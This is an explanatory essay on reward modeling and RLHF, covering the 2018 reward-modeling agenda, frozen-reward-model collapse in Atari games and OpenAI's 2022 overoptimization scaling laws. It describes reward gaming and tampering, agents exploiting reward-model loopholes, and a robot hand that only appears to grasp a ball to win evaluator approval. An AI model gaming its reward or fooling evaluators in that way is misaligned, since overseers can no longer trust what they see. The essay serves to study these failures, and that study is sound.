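# Reward-model overoptimization and partial observability as tests of reward modeling

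## Reward modeling and the assumptions it rests on

Reward modeling is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that behave as their users intend. A person, called the evaluator, judges samples of a system's behavior, with or without help from AI. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements so that it predicts how well the evaluator would judge a piece of behavior, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to score highly under the model. The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when applied to language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as central to the accepted recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant around the time ChatGPT came out. Newer recipes add long stretches of training on problems with checkable answers, but they still use reward models. DeepSeek,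 for example, used them for general preferences in the last training stage of its reasoning model R1.

Reward modeling trains a system to do whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model only estimates an evaluator's judgement, which may itself be wrong. Researchers have studied both sources of error. Some pushed the learned score upward and found that the true quality of the behavior first rose and then fell. Others proved that an evaluator who sees only part of what a system did can end up rewarding behavior that looks good over behavior that is good. Both results bear on assumptions that a group of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, stated in 2018 when they proposed reward modeling as a general approach to alignment.

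### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward modeling builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete run of situations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards counted for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return, J. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that aims for 70°F. At first its policy switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, the switching that earns more reward becomes more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. A language model usually fits this scheme in a single step, with the prompt as the situation, the whole answer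 as the action, and one score for the answer as the return.

People can write down a reward function for a thermostat, but nobody quite knows how to write one for a robot that should scramble an egg, and a rough formula tends to produce behavior that satisfies the formula without doing what people want. To address this problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with human comparisons. Its system ran three processes side by side. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its predicted reward. Software picked pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who marked one clip as better, called them equal, or judged them impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the comparisons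 collected so far.

Contractors supplied most of the judgements, working from a one- or two-sentence description of each task and taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, which had no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

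The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry rule, a 1952 model of paired choices. Let R(A) be the reward model's total reward over clip A. The rule sets the probability that the evaluator prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person prefers one over the other is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Elo ratings in chess likewise convert the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this rule. Since the formula uses only the difference between two totals, adding the same constant to every clip's total would change no prediction, so researchers normalize the scores before using them.

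An evaluator who chooses according to this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. Such an evaluator makes mistakes, more often when two options are close in value, but is never biased toward one kind of mistake. Christiano and colleagues found this assumption about people slightly too generous, because it implies that the chance of a wrong choice falls toward zero as the gap in value between clips widens, whereas real raters make careless mistakes at a constant rate. They therefore added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for careless mistakes but not for a rater who reliably prefers the wrong clip. The reward model learns that rater's preference as if it were the goal.

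The same experiments included a small example of evaluators being unable to see something that mattered. The standard robotics tasks penalize large torques in the robot's joints, but torques are not visible on video. The researchers removed the penalty, reasoning that a reward with an invisible term could not represent the preferences of people watching clips. That is a sensible fix for a benchmark, but outside one, large torques can still matter even when evaluators cannot see them.

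### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The proxy reward is the score that the reward model gives and that training maximizes. Developers can optimize it to different degrees, so any experiment on the consequences needs a measure of how much they optimized it.

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy reward is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual measure of the amount of optimization is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a starting policy p and an optimized policy q, it is the average of log(q/p) over answers drawn from q, where q/p is how many times more likely the answer has become. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that if the optimized policy draws from the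 starting policy until an answer lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability of landing there. Accepting only the best 1% of answers therefore gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n does something close to taking the top 1/n of answers, so a first guess at its KL divergence would be log n. The exact value is slightly lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

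If u is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that have a lower proxy reward than a given answer, then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n may be the best and the other n − 1 must then fall below it. The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

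The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. A model that often produces the same answer twice moves less than the formula predicts, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound. Ties are rare enough in long free-form answers that researchers use the formula unchanged.

In best-of-n sampling, two draws produce a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, 64 draws about 3.2, and 1,000 draws about 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 draws for every answer. Best-of-n therefore works well for light optimization but takes too much compute for heavy optimization, where developers turn to reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. They often subtract from the proxy reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used both methods in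 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and plotted quality against KL divergence, which is why nearly all later work uses the measure.

### The 2018 research direction

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modeling, which had been used in video games, as a general way to align agents. They asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the intentions of their user, which is their term for the evaluator. They considered only one agent and one user. They set aside, as important but separate, the questions of whose preferences an agent should serve and how to trade one person's preferences against another's.

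Reward modeling separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from the evaluator's feedback, and reinforcement learning finds a way to reach it. The evaluator never has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. A person can see that a game of Go ended in a win without knowing which moves won it. For the same reason, the agent can outperform its teacher, which is difficult for an agent that only imitates. Developers can also inspect the goal separately from the behavior, and when the agent fails, they can check whether the reward model was wrong or the policy failed to maximize it.

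Leike and colleagues argued that the correct reward function should eliminate a family of safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off, cause side effects, or cheat when no supervisor is watching. They gave a short proof that such a function exists, provided that the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended is not empty. The function rewards the agent every few steps exactly when the history so far belongs to this set. Any policy that is optimal for the function therefore stays inside the set. The proof is sound but, as they acknowledged, leaves open whether a reward model can represent the function, whether a reasonable amount of data is enough to learn it, and whether the agent trained on it comes close enough to optimal.

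Reward modeling rests on two numbered assumptions. The first is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." The researchers support it partly by observing that most people learn to read the intentions of others, and partly by pointing out that machine learning has learned fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labeled examples. They knew that neural networks fail on inputs crafted to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data, but called these problems relevant to the assumption, not contradictory to it.

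Assumption 2 holds that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." If so, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues noted that when the space of outcomes is tiny, as with a yes-or-no question, judging the answer is as hard as finding it. They thought the assumption holds again if the evaluator also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. They did not guarantee success, and they cautioned against reading the paper as "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment." The paper set out research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales.

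Neither assumption directly addresses the evaluator's accuracy. "Sufficiently high" is not quantified, and the accuracy needed depends on how strongly training exploits the remaining errors. "Easier" refers to labor, effort or the number of insights required, so a judgement can be quick, take little effort and still be wrong. Neither assumption specifies what the evaluator gets to see. In the formal setup, the agent receives only partial observations of its environment, while the protocol by which the evaluator communicates with the agent is deliberately left open.

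### Recursive reward modeling

Some results are too hard for anyone to evaluate unaided. Examples in the 2018 paper include machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed using agents trained by reward modeling to help evaluate other agents. The evaluator first trains agent 1 with plain reward modeling on work they can judge alone. Agent 1 then helps the evaluator judge agent 2, agent 2 helps with agent 3, and so on. The helper may summarize large amounts of data, supply background, interpret the newer agent's internals or solve a sub-problem the evaluator has separated out. The researchers suggested that in practice it might be better to train all the agents together, so that each helper practices on the kind of material it will have to assess.

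Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging it directly would mean reading an entire novel for every piece of feedback. The evaluator instead has an assistant that summarizes the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each task is simpler than writing a novel and involves far less text, and most educated people could do it. The evaluator can therefore train the assistant with ordinary reward modeling, then use its reports to judge novels.

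The breakdown of the evaluation has to be exhaustive. If it omits some aspect of the result, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. For example, if no assistant checks whether the plot comes from somebody else's book, nothing in training discourages copying. The researchers hoped to handle this recursively too, with one agent proposing the breakdown and another pointing out what it leaves out. With each step, the evaluator does a smaller share of the work and takes more of it on trust.

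They supported the scheme with an analogy from complexity theory, which they credited to Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' work on AI debate from the same year. Plain reward modeling resembles the statement "there exists an x such that φ(x)", where the agent proposes a behavior x and the evaluator checks whether φ holds of it. Problems of this form whose check runs quickly make up the class NP. One example is finding a round trip through a graph that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick. One level of recursion adds a quantifier, giving "there exists an x such that for every y, φ(x, y)." Agent 2 proposes x, such as a plan, agent 1 replies with y, such as the most serious weakness it can find in the plan, and the evaluator judges the plan in light of that weakness. Each further level adds another quantifier,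 alternating between "there exists" and "for every".

Leike and colleagues concluded that the analogy supports Assumption 2, since most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. They also concluded that recursion might cover a very wide range of tasks, since mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with finitely many alternating quantifiers. The analogy is less helpful on accuracy because its φ is a perfect check. If a human's judgment replaces φ and is wrong about a few values of x, a search can find those values, and a stronger search will find them more reliably.

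The hoped-for guarantee has the form of a proof by induction. Agent 1 is aligned because the evaluator could judge it without help. If each aligned agent k − 1 helps the evaluator judge agent k well enough, every later agent is aligned too. The argument depends on reward modeling working at every step and on a bound on how errors accumulate between steps, which the researchers called an important open question.

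### Five challenges and ten remedies

The researchers listed five challenges they expected even at a single step, along with ten possible remedies, several of which address more than one challenge.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People cannot afford to label enough behavior | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
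| Feedback distribution | The reward model is unreliable on behavior unlike its training data | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | The agent collects reward through loopholes | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
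| Reward-result gap | The agent behaves badly although its reward function is right | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

The paper divides reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the feedback itself. Better reward models could in principle fix gaming, but Leike and colleagues wrote that whether they would in practice was one of the biggest open questions and "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling."

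With online feedback, the evaluator keeps judging while the agent trains, so new comparisons can close loopholes as the agent finds them. Off-policy feedback covers behavior that has not happened yet, such as hypothetical scenarios described in words. An agent with a learned model of its environment can consult the reward model while planning, before it acts. Side-constraints block an action outright, which is safer than penalizing it because a large enough later reward can outweigh a penalty. In adversarial training, agents search for weaknesses in the reward model and the evaluator labels what they find, which requires even more labels.

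The remaining remedies mostly aim to make feedback less expensive or extend what it covers. The researchers estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, as a source of information about human intentions, would cost roughly $50 million. Hierarchical feedback would let an evaluator comment on spelling and plot separately, and natural language would let them give instructions instead of bare labels. A reward model with good uncertainty estimates could prompt the agent to ask the evaluator or act cautiously on unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers acknowledged that the estimates available in 2018 were too poor for that. They also warned of a hazard from inductive bias, the tendencies built into a network's design. Common networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the predicted reward heads toward plus or minus infinity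 as inputs become more extreme.

The five challenges do not include evaluator error, though the list is not presented as complete. The paper does discuss the difficulty of judging complex work, as the motive for recursion. In its discussion of debate, a rival approach in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, the paper asks whether people can judge accurately if the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. The question applies just as well to an agent trained with rewards for pleasing an evaluator.

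### The frozen reward model

Researchers had already documented reward hacking when the 2018 paper appeared. Christiano and colleagues had run a version of their system that collected comparisons only at the start of training, from a program that knew the true reward and answered in place of a person. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. It was maximizing the part of the goal that the reward model had learned from the early clips.

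The clearest demonstration came from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that read the game's score replaced the human evaluator, so the true reward was available for checking. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. A finished reward model should make the task easier than one still being trained, but the new agent did not do significantly better than the old one in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the plots for these three games, the return according to the frozen reward model climbs throughout training while the return according to the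 game collapses. Leike and colleagues reprinted one of these plots as their example of reward gaming.

Hero is the most instructive of the three games. Its reward model agreed well with the game's score over 1,000-step sequences from the policy trained alongside it, so it would have passed a check on familiar play. The reward models for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye agreed poorly even on that kind of behavior. High accuracy on the behavior seen so far did not protect against an agent that was free to try other behavior. The evidence is limited in that each plot follows a single run over training time. It shows that the collapse can happen, but it cannot be used to predict how much optimization a particular reward model will withstand.

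Ibarz and colleagues found the comparison with their normal procedure encouraging. While an evaluator kept labeling clips, exploits appeared in them and the predicted reward for those exploits fell once they were labeled. Persistent reward hacking occurred only when feedback had stopped. Scores still dipped temporarily during online training while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

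The few runs with human evaluators had a different problem. People did clearly worse than the score-reading program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the character's death, which the game's score does not. Across the games they also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This led to what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent stayed in one spot and repeated fruitless actions that the reward model scored highly. More feedback from the same people would not obviously have helped, because online feedback corrects a reward model that departs from the evaluator's judgement, and here the reward model had learned that judgement faithfully enough.

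## The 2022 experiment that measured overoptimization

The Atari plots showed that an agent's true score can collapse, but not how much optimization against a particular reward model causes a collapse. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set out to measure this for language models. They wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimization, and to learn how the curve changes with the size of the reward model, the amount of data used to train it, the size of the policy and the method of optimization.

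### A gold reward model in place of people

The main obstacle to measuring overoptimization was the number of human labels required. Estimating how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's takes many comparisons, especially when the two policies are close in quality, and fitting a curve means repeating the estimate at many points for many reward models. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human evaluators with a model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that OpenAI had already built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward.

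Most experiments started from a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on answers written by people. One comparison also used a policy with 6 billion. The policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions, and the gold model scored both. The answer with the higher gold reward always counted as the preferred one. The researchers held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for checking and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance. They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the resulting answers, but the researchers did not use these scores in the optimization.

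The researchers shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. They also rescaled the proxies after the experiments, because labels that always favor the better answer don't show how close the two answers were. They had tried drawing the labels at random, with the better answer more likely to win, but this gave noisier results.

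For best-of-n, the 2022 experiment saved computing time by using an estimator that OpenAI describes in its explainer on Goodhart's law. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the proxy ranks them from worst to best. The answer at rank i is the best in every group of n that combines it with n − 1 of the i − 1 answers below it. Weighting each answer's gold reward by the fraction of all possible groups of n in which it is the best, then adding the results, estimates the average gold reward of best-of-n. The same N answers can be used for every n up to N.

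The paper's appendix illustrates the process with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy reward model in this example had 12 million parameters.

| Draws | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
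| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws were enough to find the right answer, but further draws replaced it with worse answers that had higher proxy rewards. The gold reward varies irregularly on a single prompt, as it does here, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

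### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. They chose the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For example, suppose the starting policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and optimization shifts that distribution up by m without changing its shape. The KL divergence is then m²/(2s²), so m = √2·s·d. The average proxy reward therefore rises linearly with d, and doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence.

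The gold reward R follows the proxy reward up at first and then bends away from it. Two formulas fitted the averages:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theory, and they fitted the coefficients α and β to the data. The values depend on the reward model and the optimization method. In each formula, α sets how fast the gold reward would rise without overoptimization, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain.

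For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold reward peaks there, with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where it equals 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Reaching the peak with best-of-n takes about 1,400 draws per answer. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5.

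| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Four draws already give more than half of the best possible gain, and 64 draws give more than nine tenths of it. With coefficients like these, a developer who keeps adding draws wastes compute long before seriously reducing the gain. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so overshooting somewhat loses little, and losing the whole gain would take 200 billion draws per answer, which nobody is going to run.

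In the reinforcement learning formula, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Because α/β is in an exponent, small changes in β move the peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats. With β = 0.4, it is at 20 nats. The coefficients of the two formulas are not interchangeable. Using the best-of-n values from the table in the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at about 3,000 nats.

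The logarithm also gives the curve an infinite slope at the origin, because −β log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula probably does not hold there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removed the infinite slope but made the formula much worse at predicting data it had not been fitted to. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d worked, but it required a third coefficient, and the best-fitting exponent was so small that the result was almost the same as the logarithm.

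Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold reward well for up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. They had seen no data in that range when they chose the formula, so they could not have shaped it to fit. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because they chose its shape after seeing all the data, as they explain in the version published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. They fitted its coefficients to only the early part of each curve and checked how well the formula predicted the rest.

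The tested range matters in practice because, in settings such as summarization, OpenAI had typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It looks nearly linear in d but curves slightly, and their fits underestimated it at higher KL divergences. This is awkward because the proxy reward is the only one of the two rewards that a developer sees during ordinary training. It keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall, so a developer can't tell from the proxy reward alone when the decline begins.

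### What moves the peak

The size of the reward model had the clearest effect. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. Both coefficients of the best-of-n formula changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β. They could therefore predict the highest gold reward that a reward model of a given size would allow. Lambert's course slides, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, summarize the plots: with larger proxies, gold reward peaks later and falls more gently, while with small ones it falls much more sharply under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

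More data also helped, but only above a threshold. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. The researchers checked whether the cause was too few training steps, and found that repeating the same comparisons barely helped. A proxy that saw 2,000 comparisons four times had an error of 0.684 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.686 for one that saw them once and 0.693 for guessing. A proxy that saw 8,000 different comparisons once, which takes the same number of training steps as seeing 2,000 four times, reached 0.655.

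Beyond the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data, but they did not cross the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and might be an artifact of their setup. They did not find a formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) set out to find one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

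The researchers also suspected that reward models with the same held-out error would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that error through size or through data. If so, developers could estimate how robust a reward model is without optimizing against it. The results only weakly supported this. The Atari reward model for Hero is a reason for caution, since its accuracy on familiar play did not protect it from being exploited.

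Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy to see whether a larger policy would be better at finding the reward model's mistakes and so overoptimize sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy reward and gold reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was also almost the same for both. One explanation they offered is that this kind of optimization mostly reweights answers the starting policy could already give, which would make a larger policy a better starting point but not a stronger optimizer. They tested only two policy sizes, and in a post about the paper Gao and colleagues called this evidence "very preliminary."

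This matters for any plan to apply reward modeling to increasingly capable agents. If larger policies overoptimized much sooner, each new generation of agents would need a much better reward model just to keep overoptimization from getting worse. The experiment found no sign of this between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far larger.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the plots. Best-of-n only picks among answers from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

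Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence measures optimization well within one method but is poor for comparing methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed shift can also change the policy's behavior substantially while barely raising the KL divergence. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak in gold reward.

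Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with KL divergence penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized one but the same gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence, but a developer could have reached the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping early.

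Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. In the online discussion they were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper, though they had also seen the same behavior in other environments. A reader there pointed out that if penalized and unpenalized policies have different proxy rewards at the same KL divergence, they must be different policies, yet the gold model scores them equally. The reply was only a guess that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL divergence and that the extra steps do something strange. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also has a built-in restraint that discourages large changes from one update to the next. This restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

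### Goodhart effects and the two coefficients

The pattern of rising and then falling quality is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, according to Lambert, the policy gets better at earning proxy reward on both new and old prompts, but the proxy reward measures something other than the goal.

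*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce the effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret α and β. They set aside the adversarial mechanism, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, because they thought their models were too weak to do this.

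A regressional Goodhart effect occurs when the measure is the goal plus some error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height. Similarly, the answers with the highest proxy rewards tend to be good answers that the proxy also overrated.

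The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let X be the gold reward of an answer and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose both are normally distributed with an average of zero. For normal variables, the best estimate of X from the sum is the sum multiplied by the covariance of X with the sum and divided by the variance of the sum. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of the sum is Var(X) + Var(Z). An answer with proxy reward x therefore has an expected gold reward of

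x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Raising the proxy reward from 2 to 4 then raises the expected gold reward only from 1 to 2, so half of the apparent gain is error. If the error has three times the variance of the gold reward, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues proved that the formula also holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within a narrow range.

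Under the same assumptions, if X and Z each have a variance of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2. By the earlier formula for a sliding normal distribution, the proxy reward then rises by 2d and the gold reward by d, so α = 1 and the gold reward falls behind the proxy reward by 1 for each unit of d. The researchers interpret α this way in general: because the proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, the difference between its slope and α measures the regressional effect. This interpretation is looser for reinforcement learning, where the gold reward curve has no proper slope at the origin and α is just the gain at one nat.

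Independent errors of this kind cannot explain the peak. With such errors, the expected gold reward is a fixed positive fraction of the proxy reward, so it rises whenever the proxy reward does. The measured gold reward fell, so either the errors violated the assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when optimization pushes behavior outside the range where the measure tracked the goal. In Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expected extremal effects to be mostly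 responsible for the fall in gold reward, and therefore for β. The smooth decline of β as reward models get larger would then mean that larger models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when the measure depends on something that accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers are both better and longer, for example, a reward model may learn to score length, and optimization will then produce longer answers that are no more informative. Because length doesn't itself make answers better, this happens even at ordinary lengths, whereas the extremal effect appears only once answers become unusually long. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to appear in their data as part of the shortfall in α, as regressional effects do.

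Extremal effects may not be the right explanation for β. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, a goal plus an error, and finds that normally distributed errors do little harm, which agrees with the calculation above. But when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, large errors are much more common, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from huge errors. A falling curve could therefore result from a reward model that is occasionally very wrong about ordinary answers, without any shift toward unfamiliar ones. Gao and colleagues noted that the error distribution might violate their assumptions, but they did not test which explanation was right.

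One commenter on the researchers' post doubted that Goodhart effects could be separated so neatly. Gao and colleagues largely agreed. They maintained that independent errors meeting the conditions of their proof can be cleanly separated, but called the rest "a bit blurry." The objection is a good one, because no experiment in the paper varied the reward model's errors and the novelty of the policy's answers independently. Matching the effects to the two fitted numbers is therefore a plausible interpretation, and the formulas would predict the gold reward equally well if it were wrong.

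The interpretation of α and β matters for choosing a remedy. If β reflects unfamiliar answers, new comparisons of those answers should help, and the researchers assumed this when they derived a formula for repeated rounds of training. If α reflects independent errors, further rounds would not reduce the loss it causes.

### Labels that are right by construction

In this experiment, the gold model's scores define which answers are good, and the labels always agree with those scores, so every label is correct. The curves therefore measure what happens when a learned reward model departs from its labels, but not what happens when labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues described these as two separate sources of overoptimization and called the absence of the second the main limitation of their work. They said labels can be wrong for reasons ranging from people choosing an option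 that only appears to match their intent to deeper philosophical difficulties in defining someone's preferences.

For the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so by the experiment's standard the answer from 30,000 draws was better than the answer from ten. A person who asked the riddle would prefer the sponge. The gold model was trained to imitate human judgement and makes mistakes, so optimization that exploits a mistake it shares with the proxy counts as an improvement.

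Shared mistakes also make the measured curves too optimistic about the first source of overoptimization. The gold model and the proxies use the same GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may well be correlated. Gao and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so this problem affects the favorable results for large reward models most. The paper also covers only one environment, the InstructGPT prompts, although the researchers saw visually similar results with WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web.

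In the online discussion, Gao and colleagues divided the problem further, into three gaps. First, reward models are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Second, they fit the training data imperfectly. Third, the data may not reflect what people intend, because evaluators can only judge what they can perceive and may choose whatever looks good. The synthetic experiment covers the first two gaps. They suggested that the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system a goal that matches human intentions.

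In Christiano and colleagues' work on human feedback, which Gao and colleagues cite, a simulated robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people judging the video clips thought they were rewarding a grasp. A larger reward model would have predicted their judgements more accurately, and a policy trained on it would have been at least as good at producing the illusion. In the two fitted laws, a better reward model raises the peak of a curve that measures the evaluator's approval.

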